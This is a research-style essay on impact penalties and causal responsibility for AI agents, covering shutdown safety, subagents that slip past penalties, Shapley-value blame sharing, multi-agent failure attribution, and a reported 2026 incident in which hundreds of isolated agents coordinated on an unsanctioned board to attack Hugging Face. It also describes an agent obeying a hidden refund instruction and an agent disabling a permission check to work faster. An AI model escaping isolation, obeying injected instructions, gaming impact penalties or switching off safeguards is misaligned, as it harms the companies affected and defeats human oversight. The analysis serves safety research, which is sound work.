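Turner once listed properties that an impact measure should have, including safety under shutdown. The measure should penalize a plan that would do great damage if someone disabled the agent halfway through, even if the finished plan would do none. His example was juggling bombs. He no longer endorses grading measures by that list, but this requirement is still useful for distinguishing the baselines.

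Suppose the agent starts the five-step timer and intends to cancel it four steps later. If it succeeds, the archive survives and the agent receives no penalty under the baseline of inaction from the start. If there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody switches the agent off, the archive has a 3.9% chance of being lost. If the shutdown also ends the episode, the agent never receives a penalty for that loss.

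With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 95.1 as soon as it starts the timer. Since a noop amounts to being switched off, the rollout predicts what happens if somebody switches the agent off now and leaves it off. That meets Turner's requirement, but it penalizes the plan as if shutdown were certain. Turner's earlier responsibility rule fails the requirement, because under that rule an agent could push a vase off a table without penalty as long as it planned to catch the vase.

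Research on shutdown often leaves out backup causes that the agent sets up itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the problem as two conditions: in specified circumstances, the agent shuts down when asked, and it doesn't try to prevent the request. An agent that starts the timer and then shuts down when asked satisfies both. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a stricter standard, shutdown instructability, which also requires that shutting down is never harmful. An agent fails that condition if only it can cancel a running timer.

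*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) adopts the criterion that any subagents the agent creates must also obey shutdown commands. Its low-impact term still uses a last-step noop baseline. In the paper's one-round game, this term compares states only one step ahead, so a five-step timer would register only if one of the auxiliary rewards tracked it. As a further protection in that game, the agent must wait for a person's approval before it acts.

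A criterion about subagents also needs a definition of a subagent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong replaces the second robot with a boulder that rolls past the red button. The boulder's momentum keeps it from turning south, just as the robot's program does, and he sees no principled way to say that one of them had the option of turning south and the other didn't.

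### Tracing the damage back to the agent

A test for production doesn't need that distinction. Under Hall's definition, the agent's command produces the start of the timer, the timer's run produces the erasure, and by Transitivity the agent produces the erasure. The delay and the noops in between make no difference. When the agent sets up a spare job and then erases the archive itself, the agent's deletion produces the erasure and the spare job produces nothing, so the agent is responsible for one erased archive. The test also gives the same result for the robot and the boulder, since the agent built one and pushed the other.

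The chain of causal production has no natural end. If the subagent runs for a year, the agent helped to produce everything the subagent did, including its responses to people the agent never met. The designers who built the agent helped to produce it too. A commenter on Armstrong's post illustrated the difficulty by asking about parents whose son walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on the son's age, among much else, and causal production doesn't take age into account. Turner replied that responsibility was a "red herring" in measuring impact. That position is easier to defend for a measure of the agent's power than for a penalty on particular losses, which has to assign each loss to somebody.

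The chain of production can also break. If the subagent only removes a lock and a stranger then erases the files, the erasure depends on removing the lock but is not produced by it.

Some of Armstrong's cases contain no damage to trace. A subagent standing next to the red button has produced only a robot's position, and a robot that gives up moving south has produced even less. Armstrong worries about what the subagent could do next, but production relates only events that occur. Even in the timer case, the erasure happens five steps after the agent acts. To penalize the agent when it acts, a designer has to simulate the future and trace production inside the simulation, which requires the same forecast as a rollout.

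## Harms with more causes than were needed

In the archive cases, one cause took effect first, and a detailed enough log would show which. In what philosophers call symmetric overdetermination, more causes than the effect needed act together, and none cuts off another. An example is the forest fire started by both lightning and a match, either of which could have started it alone. Software agents are more likely to encounter this problem as a threshold harm, meaning damage that occurs once enough separate contributions have added up.

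### A hundred reports at midnight

Suppose 100 agents share a company's server. Each can schedule a report for midnight, and the server fails if 60 or more reports start together. A report earns its agent 2 points of task reward, and a failure loses the company 1,000 points.

One night all 100 agents schedule their reports and the server fails. Cancelling any one report would leave 99, and the server would still fail, so each agent's but-for contribution is 0. The 100 penalties total 0, although the agents' reports alone brought the server down. On another night exactly 60 agents schedule reports and the server fails again. Cancelling any one report would leave 59 and the server would survive, so each agent's penalty is the full 1,000, and the penalties total 60,000 for a loss of 1,000.

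A noop baseline gives these results because it replaces one agent's action and leaves everyone else's unchanged. It also allows the agents to settle into either of two habits. If 59 of them run reports every night, nobody else will join, since the 60th agent would incur a penalty of 1,000 to earn 2. If all 100 run reports, nobody will stop, since an agent that stopped would lose 2 points and avoid no penalty. The penalty can't move the agents out of this second habit, which brings down the server every night. It can even make matters worse, because when exactly 60 reports are due, all 60 agents could escape their penalties by persuading a 61st to join.

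Holding an actual fact fixed, as Halpern did with Billy's rock, doesn't help here, because all 100 reports ran and all of them added load. To make one report decisive, we have to suppose that 40 others did not run. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test allows this. Under the test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Each report is necessary to some sufficient set of exactly 60 reports, so all 100 are causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) compares the NESS test with Halpern's own definition.

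Hall's account of production plausibly gives the same result, since any of the reports could have helped bring the server down on a night when only 60 ran. But both accounts only determine whether something is a cause, and a penalty has to be a number. Penalizing each of the 100 causes for the full harm would give a total of 100,000.

### Dividing the damage

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides a total among those who jointly brought it about, so that the shares always add up to the total. If the reports start one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the damage its report adds when it starts, averaged over all possible orders. In every order the 60th report brings the server down, and each of the 100 agents is equally likely to be 60th, so each bears 1/100 of the damage, or 10 points.

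Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how far an event was from being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the effect depended on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if it isn't a cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote matters, so the degree is 1/6. When 100 agents run reports, 40 others have to drop out before a given report is decisive, so its degree is 1/41.

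The table shows each measure multiplied by the damage of 1,000. The first number is one agent's penalty, and the number in brackets is the total for all the agents that ran reports.

| Reports | But-for penalty | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 60 | 1,000 (60,000) | 16.7 (1,000) | 1,000 (60,000) |
| 61 | 0 (0) | 16.4 (1,000) | 500 (30,500) |
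| 100 | 0 (0) | 10 (1,000) | 24.4 (2,439) |

Either alternative corrects this behaviour. If all 100 agents run reports, each would rather give up 2 points than take a penalty of 10 or 24.4, so agents drop out until 59 remain. The degree of responsibility is a clumsy way to set the penalty because it wasn't designed to divide damage. The penalties don't add up to the loss, and each agent's penalty halves when a 61st report joins 60 others. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults, which suits it better. An engineer can infer from a degree of 1/41 that cancelling 40 of the reports would not have saved the server.

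The Shapley value can fail to prevent the damage when the reports are worth more. If each report is worth 12 points and at least 84 agents run one, each agent's share of the damage is below 12, so each keeps running its report. All 100 agents together produce 1,200 points of value and 1,000 points of damage. If only 59 had run reports, they would have produced 708 points of value and no damage.

The shares also depend on what counts as one agent. Suppose a single operator runs 50 of the 100 agents. Counted separately, their shares total 500. If the designer treats them as one participant adding 50 units of load, that participant is decisive whenever at least 10 of the other 50 reports arrive before it. That happens in 41 of its 51 possible positions in the order, so its share is about 804. The but-for test would assign the group the full 1,000, since the server would have survived without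 its reports. The calculation doesn't determine whether 50 copies of one model are one agent or 50.

A deeper objection is that an agent's share of a harm may have nothing to do with what the agent can change. If 99 other reports will run whatever the agent does, a Shapley penalty makes it give up its report, and the server fails anyway. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) objects to equal shares in general, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. If each counts as having saved five, any of them has a reason to stay with the group instead of leaving to save one other person, who will otherwise die. The Shapley value also credits each rescuer with five lives. The degree of responsibility is 1/2, which would credit each with 12.5 lives and make the mistake worse. The fifth rescuer should leave,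 and the but-for test gives that answer.

### Whether one contribution matters

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the usual starting point for arguments about joint harm. In a case from chapter 3, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought that considering only the effects of single acts was a mistake, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

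Kagan objects that this leaves the individual without clear instructions. A group may have a duty to act differently, but "I am not the group", and a person who inherits the group's duty may find that it conflicts with an individual one. The designer of the 100 agents is better placed, because she can compare the night of the failure with a night when none of them ran a report. This lets her assign the group a harm of 1,000, counted once. She still has to turn that into something each agent will respond to, so she is back to dividing the 1,000 into shares or assigning all of it to every agent. She can't settle this by asking which agents should have acted differently, because any 41 of the 100 could have saved the server by not running a report.

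Kagan's solution evaluates individual acts. He grants that most contributions make no difference, but argues that in many cases one of them triggers the harm and nobody knows which. If *n* people together do harm worth *B* and gain *g*, each has a 1/*n* chance of triggering the harm and is sure to gain *g*/*n*. The expected harm of taking part is therefore *B*/*n*, which exceeds *g*/*n* whenever the total harm exceeds the total gain.

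If a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25, a customer who buys one chicken has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more. On average, the purchase causes one chicken's suffering, as it would if the butcher replaced each bird individually.

An impact penalty can use the same reasoning. The designer averages the agent's but-for contribution over what the other agents might do, given what the agent knew when it chose, instead of computing it from what they did. If every number of other reports from 0 to 99 is equally likely, the chance of exactly 59 is 1/100 and the expected penalty is 10. This equals the Shapley value, which averages over random orders and so treats every number of earlier arrivals as equally likely. With that much uncertainty, the but-for penalty again deters a report worth 2.

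Agents usually know more than that. Suppose each of the other 99 agents independently runs a report with the same probability. The table assumes the agent in question runs its own report.

| Probability that each other agent runs a report | Chance that the server fails | Expected but-for penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 13.0 |
| 0.6 | 58% | 81.2 |
| 0.7 | 99% | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | 0.002 |
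| 0.9 | over 99.9% | less than 0.001 |

The penalty is highest when the number of other agents running reports is likely to be near the threshold, and it falls to zero as the failure becomes certain. It deters an agent at 0.6, but at 0.8 the agent runs the report, and so does every other agent that reasons the same way. An agent that learns by trial and error would reach the same result more slowly. If it joins a system where nine in ten agents already run reports, its own report will almost never determine whether the failure happens, so it will almost never receive the penalty.

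Kagan's butcher shop example shows the limit of his argument. He imagines a light over the counter that is green while a purchase makes no difference and yellow when the next one will trigger an order. A customer who sees a green light knows that buying a chicken harms no chickens. An agent that can read the server's schedule at 11 p.m. and finds 80 reports on it is in the same position. Without the light, Kagan's argument works because the triggers repeat at 25, 50 and 75 sales, so a customer can know the shop is busy without knowing how close the next order is. The server has only one threshold, and a large crowd of agents is clear evidence that the reports have passed it. If the company rented an extra machine for every 25 reports, Kagan's argument would work however many agents took part.

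Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the expected-consequences reply given by Kagan, Parfit, Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross. In real supply chains, he points out, shops throw food away and suppliers absorb small changes in demand, so one purchase may have a far smaller effect on average than the total effect divided by the number of buyers. The objection is empirical, and its force varies from case to case. It carries over easily to servers. If a scheduler postpones reports whenever the load gets close to 60, the number that start will almost never be exactly 60, and the expected penalty for each report will be far below 10 even if nobody can read the schedule.

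In other cases, no single act seems to trigger the harm. Kagan, adapting Parfit again, describes a victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Flipping one more switch makes no difference that the victim can feel, but flipping all of them causes terrible pain. Expected harm is no help if no switch has any chance of making a felt difference, but Kagan argues that there are no pure cases of this kind. Nefsky, who calls the whole family "Collective Harm Cases", replies that Kagan has not shown this.

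For a penalty, this dispute matters less than the choice of deviation measure. If each report slows the server by half a second and the measure counts the delay in seconds, 100 agents are penalized for a total of 50 seconds, and the but-for test works. If the measure ignores any change of less than a second, no agent is penalized.

Nefsky proposes that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided the contribution is not superfluous. Roughly, a contribution is not superfluous if the outcome might still fail to occur for lack of such contributions. A report is not superfluous while the number of other reports is in doubt, even if the chance of being decisive is one in a million, but it becomes superfluous once 60 others are certain. When failure is probable but not certain, a penalty based on this idea would work better than one based on expected impact.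 It would still allow the 100th agent to join 99 committed ones. Walsh, writing on collective harm in a student journal, accepts that individuals can make non-superfluous contributions but denies that this is enough to oblige them to change their behaviour, and places the responsibility on the collective.

Kagan's reply can make a but-for penalty work when the agents are uncertain how many reports there will be, the numbers they consider possible include the threshold, and the designer averages over those numbers instead of using the actual one. The assumption that the others choose independently fails for copies of a single model. If 100 copies receive the same instructions and almost always make the same choice, the number of reports is usually near 0 or near 100, and hardly ever exactly 60. To detect the damage, the designer would have to replace every copy's choice with a noop at once.

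### Two AIs and an asteroid

A designer might try to avoid this dependence on the others by assuming that they do nothing, as Armstrong once proposed. In his example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could destroy it if somebody supplied the right coordinates. An AI with an impact penalty would refuse to supply them, since saving the planet is an enormous impact. So Armstrong asks two AIs, *X* and *Y*, for one coordinate each. Each computes its impact assuming that something will scramble the other's output.

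*X* reasons that the laser will miss because the y-coordinate will be wrong, so supplying the correct x-coordinate changes very little. *Y* reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. Both coordinates are correct, so the laser destroys the asteroid and saves the Earth, even though each AI had a low impact given that the other was off. Armstrong intended this as a way of getting large benefits from low-impact systems, but two such systems could just as well do large damage without either incurring a penalty.

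Neither assumption about the other participants is reliable across this case, the gunmen and the server. The table shows the share of the result that would be attributed to one participant.

| Case | Others do what they actually did | Others do nothing | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gunmen, either shot enough | 0 | All | 1/2 |
| Two coordinates, both needed | All | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 reports, 60 needed | 0 | 0 | 1/100 |

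Assuming that the others do nothing works for the gunmen, because each shot would have killed on its own. It fails for the coordinates, which have no effect separately. Both assumptions fail for the server, because one report is too few to bring it down and 99 are more than enough. The Shapley value gives a sensible share in all three cases because it considers every group of other participants.

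Armstrong later found a flaw in his scheme. Instead of just reporting its coordinate, *X* could build a robot that reports the coordinate if *Y* is off and does something else if *Y* is on. The penalty covers only the world where *Y* is off, and the robot is harmless in that world. In the actual world *Y* is on, and nothing limits what the robot does. This resembles his subagent, which also behaved well in the situation the penalty covered.

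Armstrong argued that a robot that behaved the same way in both situations would be safe, because it would have to be low-impact in the situation that counts. He therefore suggested forbidding *X* from producing any output that would let a superintelligent observer work out that *Y*'s status mattered. He presented this as an idea that needed further work.

A commenter on the original proposal pointed out a simpler danger. If *Y* is off, the asteroid hits, and nothing *X* does will have consequences afterwards. *X* could run a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware, choosing investors who would not ask for their money back before the impact. The assumption that *Y* is off makes the coordinate look harmless, but it also implies that every long-term harm would have happened anyway.

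### Seven hundred agents and one target

In July 2026, a group of AI agents jointly caused serious harm while OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. The agents ran in separate environments that were supposed to isolate them from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

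Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. METR also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and the attack went ahead without it. Overdetermination would produce this pattern, but one refusal doesn't show how many more agents could have refused without stopping the attack.

Unlike the 100 reports, the agents were not interchangeable. A few of them made the discoveries that the rest used, and hundreds turned to the attack within hours of one such discovery. Assigning each agent an equal share of 1/700 would hide the possibility that an agent behind an early breakthrough was decisive while a late arrival made no difference. But METR's evidence doesn't establish that any single agent was indispensable, because nobody reran the events with one agent removed.

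The agent that founded the message board may not have been necessary for the attack, even though the attack grew out of projects that agents organised there. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so a channel would probably have existed anyway. The founder's board became far more popular, though, and it is unknown whether the earlier one would have attracted as many agents without it.

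There is somewhat better evidence that the group mattered. METR judges that, in the shared research before the attack, the agents reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though it says the difficulty of those milestones is hard to judge without further experiments. Activity also fell sharply on 12 July, after all the main coordinators of the attack had stopped running. But the drop may have had other causes, because many other agents stopped at the same time and the attack had not found what the agents were looking for.

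A Shapley calculation would require knowing what every possible subset of the 700 agents would have achieved, and it would need a total to divide among them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a short summary of the same title that the extent of the security compromise was outside the investigation's scope. Locating the decisive steps in the agents' logs would not supply that total.

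What counts as one agent matters more here than which formula is used. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. A noop baseline that idles one instance leaves some 699 others at work, while one that idles every instance of the internal model leaves about 35.

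## Finding the step that made a team of language-model agents fail

Nobody reran the Hugging Face attack with one agent removed. But most teams of language-model agents do much smaller jobs, such as answering a question with a web browser and a calculator, and a developer can often rerun a job that fails. Since 2025, researchers have studied which agent and which step made such a run fail, a problem they call failure attribution. They usually apply a but-for test to a single step.

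### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition of the failure-causing step that most later work uses. One agent acts at each step, and a run is the sequence of states and actions *τ* = (*s₀*, *a₀*, *s₁*, *a₁*, …). *Z*(*τ*) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step *t* of a failed run is a decisive error if keeping everything before it, replacing the action *aₜ* with a correct one and letting the run continue gives *Z* = 0. When a run has several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest as the cause.

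This is the but-for test, and the intervention is replacing *aₜ*. The test compares the step with a correct action, instead of the noop an impact penalty would use, so somebody has to know what the correct action was.

The earliest-step rule is a tie-break added to the but-for test. Suppose a researcher agent copies an out-of-date price and a reviewer agent approves it without checking it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so both are but-for causes, yet the rule assigns all the blame to the researcher.

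### Two wrong numbers

The definition works less well when either of two errors would have been enough to make the team fail. Suppose a team must calculate a shop's revenue. At step 2 one agent reads the price as 12 instead of 10, and at step 4 another reads the quantity as 300 instead of 200.

| Correction | Price | Quantity | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 300 | 3,600 |
| Step 2 only | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
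| Step 4 only | 12 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Both | 10 | 200 | 2,000 (right) |

The run fails when max(*P*, *Q*) is 1, where *P* is 1 if the agents misread the price and *Q* is 1 if they misread the quantity. The same equation describes a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. The agents misread both, so correcting only one mistake doesn't save the run. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step only for runs that some single correction would rescue, so this run has no decisive step, and there is no earliest one to pick.

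In the original definition, Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make step 2 decisive, because correcting the price would also correct the quantity two steps later. But it would also make a harmless spelling mistake at step 1 decisive, because correcting that would correct everything after it. *ReCast* (2026) has a more workable version, in which the same system runs again from the corrected step. The second agent may or may not misread the quantity again, so whether step 2 is decisive depends on chance.

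Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, change the definition for runs like this one. When no single correction is enough, they pick the step whose correction reduces the failure most. If the answer counts only as right or wrong, the two steps tie at zero. Their procedure breaks the tie in an odd way. A language model writes a corrected version of the whole run, and the method then swaps in the corrected steps in order and scores the gain from each. Correcting the price gains nothing, and correcting the quantity afterwards gains everything, so the second agent takes all the blame for having acted later. (The actual score is the similarity between a simulated answer and the right one, so the first agent might get a little of the blame.)

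### Labels from reading

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of the runs, one team per question, and these runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and last up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They did not rerun any step after correcting it. Their guidelines were to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest decisive one, and to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. A run with two errors that were each enough to make it fail therefore gets only one culprit. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

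In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the runs and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own mistakes, and in seven the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label on 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model find the agent and step labeled as causing the failure: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it saw an error, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, at 53.5% accuracy, but did worse than random at naming the step. Going step by step was best for naming the step, at 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for picking a step at random.

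Later methods do much better. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each one named the labelled step.

| Method | Short runs (126) | Long runs (58) | Told the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 | No |
| Step by step, Zhang and colleagues | 15.3 | 8.8 | No |
| FAMAS | 23.8 | 41.4 | Yes |
| CHIEF | 45.6 | 29.3 | No |
| *DCFA*, best of six models on each set | 53.2 | 24.1 | Yes |
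| EMFA | 50.0 | 32.8 | No |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA. Both methods use a language model to work out which steps used the output of which earlier steps, and then trace the wrong answer back through those links. This tracing is closer to production than to dependence, and in the revenue example it would lead back to both misreadings. EMFA then asks a model which of the candidate steps, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. When Liao and colleagues removed the tracing and kept only a search for unproductive loops, accuracy on the long runs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

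EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the long runs is only two runs out of 58, which means little when so many labels are doubtful. Newer models don't always do better. EMFA scored 32.8% on the long runs with GPT-4o but 24.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, possibly because EMFA's prompts suit the older model.

Larger datasets are now available. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 runs from Who&When Pro and 219 from another collection, TraceElephant. For at least part of its data, it keeps only runs with a single error, which excludes cases like the two wrong numbers from testing. High scores on the new data also need careful interpretation, because always naming the last step is right 49.4% of the time in the Who&When Pro runs that *RecordRoute* (2026) examines.

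### Rerunning the team

EMFA never carries out the hypothetical correction it relies on. Liao and colleagues point out that the experts labelled the runs the same way, so a high score means that a model's answer matches that of people who read the same log. Xia and colleagues' judge doesn't carry out the correction either, and in *DCFA* a language model predicts the result.

FAMAS reruns the team many times and looks for steps that are associated with failure. This uses about 432,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for each long run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. But its accuracy still measures how often it agrees with the experts' labels.

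Ma and colleagues measured something else, namely whether a failed run succeeds after a repair. Their system, DoVer, works as follows:

1. It splits the log into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a model guesses which step went wrong.
3. A model turns the guess into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent gave to another agent.
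4. The system restores the state just before that step, makes the edit and lets the team carry on.

Editing the suspected step and rerunning the team turned 18% of the failed runs on one set of questions into successes, and 28% on another. With a different team on mathematics problems, the figure was 49%. The reruns confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the guesses about which step caused the failure, partly because a failed rerun counts against a guess only if the team carried out the edit. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each rescue the same run, which is a reason to distrust any label that identifies a single step as the cause.

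A successful rerun is better evidence than a reading of the log, but it can still mislead. A new plan may work around a mistake without correcting it. Since language models don't give the same answer every time, the team might also have succeeded on a second try with no edit.

### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures the effect of that second try directly. It keeps the run unchanged up to step *k*, has the same model choose again at that step from the same prompt and message history, and lets the agent continue to the end. This is repeated many times to get a proportion of bad outcomes. The effect of step *k* is the difference between that proportion and the outcome of the observed run, reported with a confidence interval.

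Suppose a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order (step 1), decides to refund (step 2), issues the refund (step 3) and writes a confirmation (step 4). Suppose also that if step 2 were redrawn, the agent would decide to refund 60% of the time. Redrawing step 3 or 4 still leads to a refund, because the decision stands. Redrawing step 2 cuts the refund rate to 60%. Redrawing step 1 has the same effect because it also redraws every later step, including the decision, so the lookup appears to matter as much as the decision.

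Shah solves this by picking the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is the decision. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest step that passes their test. The lookup would not pass, because it contained nothing to correct, but a method that redraws steps without checking whether they were mistakes needs some way to exclude it.

Redrawing a decision measures how easily the outcome could have been different, not fault. The more reliably an agent does the wrong thing, the less likely the method is to detect it. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction 99% of the time, 20 reruns of the decision would contain no refusal about 82% of the time, and the method would find no responsible step. Shah's tool also lets a developer force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history or swap the model. Deleting the hidden instruction from the history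 would reveal its effect at once.

For steps that cause a failure jointly, Shah estimates Shapley values, the same averages that divided the server's damage among 100 reports. The value of a set of steps is the chance of failure when those steps stay as they were and the model redraws the rest. In one test, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and a redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3. With both steps redrawn the chance of failure is 0.09, with one kept it is 0.3, and with both kept it is 1. Each step's share is therefore

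½[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

and Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for an irrelevant third step. Redrawing one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which together far exceed the true total of 0.91.

The same arithmetic works for the two wrong numbers if each agent would misread its number again with probability 0.3. The table compares how the rules divide the blame when the answer is scored only as right or wrong.

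| Rule | Misread price (step 2) | Misread quantity (step 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one step (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the steps in order (*DCFA*) | 0 | 1 |
| Redraw one step and continue (Shah) | 0.49 | 0 |
| Shapley value (Shah) | 0.245 | 0.245 |

The third rule assigns blame to the first agent because, once the price is wrong, nothing that happens at step 4 can make the run succeed. Only the Shapley value assigns blame to both agents, in equal shares. The shares add up to 0.49 instead of 1 because a team that redrew both steps would still fail 51% of the time.

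Shah tested the estimators on small artificial models with a planted cause, and they recovered it. This is a better test than agreement with doubtful labels, but it gives little evidence about how the estimators would do on a log with 130 steps. Shah reports no results on Who&When, and the demonstration with the support agent uses simulated tools. Models running on a provider's servers don't always repeat themselves, even at the most deterministic setting, so the tool reports how often a replay matches the original actions. Shapley estimates need many more reruns than single-step ones, and the tool stops when it reaches a set budget.

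The method doesn't cover tools that change the outside world. Rerunning a refund would pay the customer twice, and nobody can replay the deletion of an archive without a copy of it. *CARE* (2026) describes a narrower kind of replay for customer-service agents in production, which varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately where feasible. When the replay can't isolate one cause, *CARE* labels the failure "multi-cause" or "unknown", an option that the experts who labelled Who&When did not have.

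## Omissions and disabled safeguards

When an answer is wrong, tracing it back through a log identifies the steps whose output went into it. The trace may not identify an agent that switched off a check that would have caught the mistake, because that agent's action added nothing to the answer. Philosophers call this double prevention, since the agent prevents something that would have prevented the harm. The but-for test counts the agent as a cause in such cases, but a test for production does not.

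### The escort and the bomber

In Hall's bombing case, Suzy flies the bomber and Billy is the escort who shoots down the enemy fighter. Let *F* be 1 if Billy fires, *N* be 1 if the enemy attacks Suzy, *S* be 1 if Suzy flies her mission and *B* be 1 if the bombing succeeds. Then

*N* = 1 − *F*

*B* = min(*S*, 1 − *N*)

In the actual case, *F*, *S* and *B* are 1 and *N* is 0. If *F* is set to 0, *N* becomes 1 and *B* becomes 0, so Billy's shot passes the but-for test.

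Nothing travels from the dogfight to the bomber, so the case conflicts with Locality. Hall rejects the reply that this is simply action at a distance, because action at a distance would then be everywhere. Suppose one collision between two balls prevents a second collision, which would have prevented a third. The third depends on the first, though no chain of events connects them. Even the classical laws of elastic collisions would then allow action at a distance, and asking which laws allow it would no longer be interesting.

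The enemy's radio orders, which caused the conflict with Intrinsicness, can be added to the equations along with a second outside fact. Let *O* be 1 if the enemy's base is about to order an attack, and let *K* be 1 if there is a bomb under the enemy's seat that is about to explode. Then

*N* = min(*O*, 1 − *K*, 1 − *F*)

| Orders to attack (*O*) | Bomb under the seat (*K*) | Would the enemy attack if Billy held his fire? | Does the bombing depend on the shot? |
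|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | No | No |

Billy's shot and Suzy's flight are the same in all three rows, but the last column is not.

### An agent that turns off a permission check

Suppose a company's storage system has a permission check that refuses bulk deletions. At 10:00 an agent that is moving files finds that the check slows it down, so it disables the check. At 14:00 a contractor's faulty script sends a command to delete the customer archive, and the storage system obeys. Let *C* be 1 if the agent disables the check, *D* be 1 if the script sends its command, *R* be 1 if the check refuses the command and *G* be 1 if the archive is gone. Then

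*R* = min(*D*, 1 − *C*)

*G* = min(*D*, 1 − *R*)

Here *C* and *D* are 1, *R* is 0 and *G* is 1. Setting *C* to 0 makes *R* equal 1 and saves the archive, so the loss depends on what the agent did. The loss also depends on the script.

Only the script produced the loss. Its command started the operations that erased the files, whereas the agent's command changed a setting and led to nothing further. Hall's definition gives the same result. If the script, the files and the storage system had existed at 10:00 without the check or the agent, the script would still have erased the archive at 14:00. The agent's command is therefore not a necessary member of the set of events that guarantees the erasure, and a penalty on what the agent produced would cover only the altered setting.

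A noop baseline with rollouts does better. If the archive is worth 100 and each step lasts a minute, the two simulated futures differ from step 240 onwards, and the penalty is 100*γ²⁴⁰, where γ is the discount. That is about 79 if γ is 0.999, but only about 9 if γ is 0.99.

But the simulation has to contain the script, and people install permission checks mostly to guard against mistakes nobody has predicted. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that such a script will run at 14:00. With the higher discount, the penalty falls to about 0.8, and an agent that gains 2 points by working faster will disable the check. If the true chance is 10%, the penalty should be 7.9 and the agent should leave the check alone. The penalty depends directly on the estimated accident rate, and rates this low are hard to estimate.

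An alarm adds another link to the causal chain, because somebody has to hear it and respond. An off switch differs because the agent may do the damage itself after disabling it. A test for causal production would then detect the damage, but not the disabling that made it possible.

### Safeguards that would have failed

Suppose the permission check was already broken. Let *H* be 1 if the check works, so that *R* = min(*D*, 1 − *C*, *H*). If *H* is 0, the check refuses nothing, and the archive is lost whatever the agent does. The loss no longer depends on the agent's command, and the agent did not produce it. This verdict seems right, even if the agent deserves criticism for trying.

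The result is harder to accept if the check works but a second agent would have disabled it at 10:05. The loss doesn't depend on the first agent's command, because the second agent would have let the script through anyway. As before, the first agent's command doesn't produce the loss either, even though it removed the protection.

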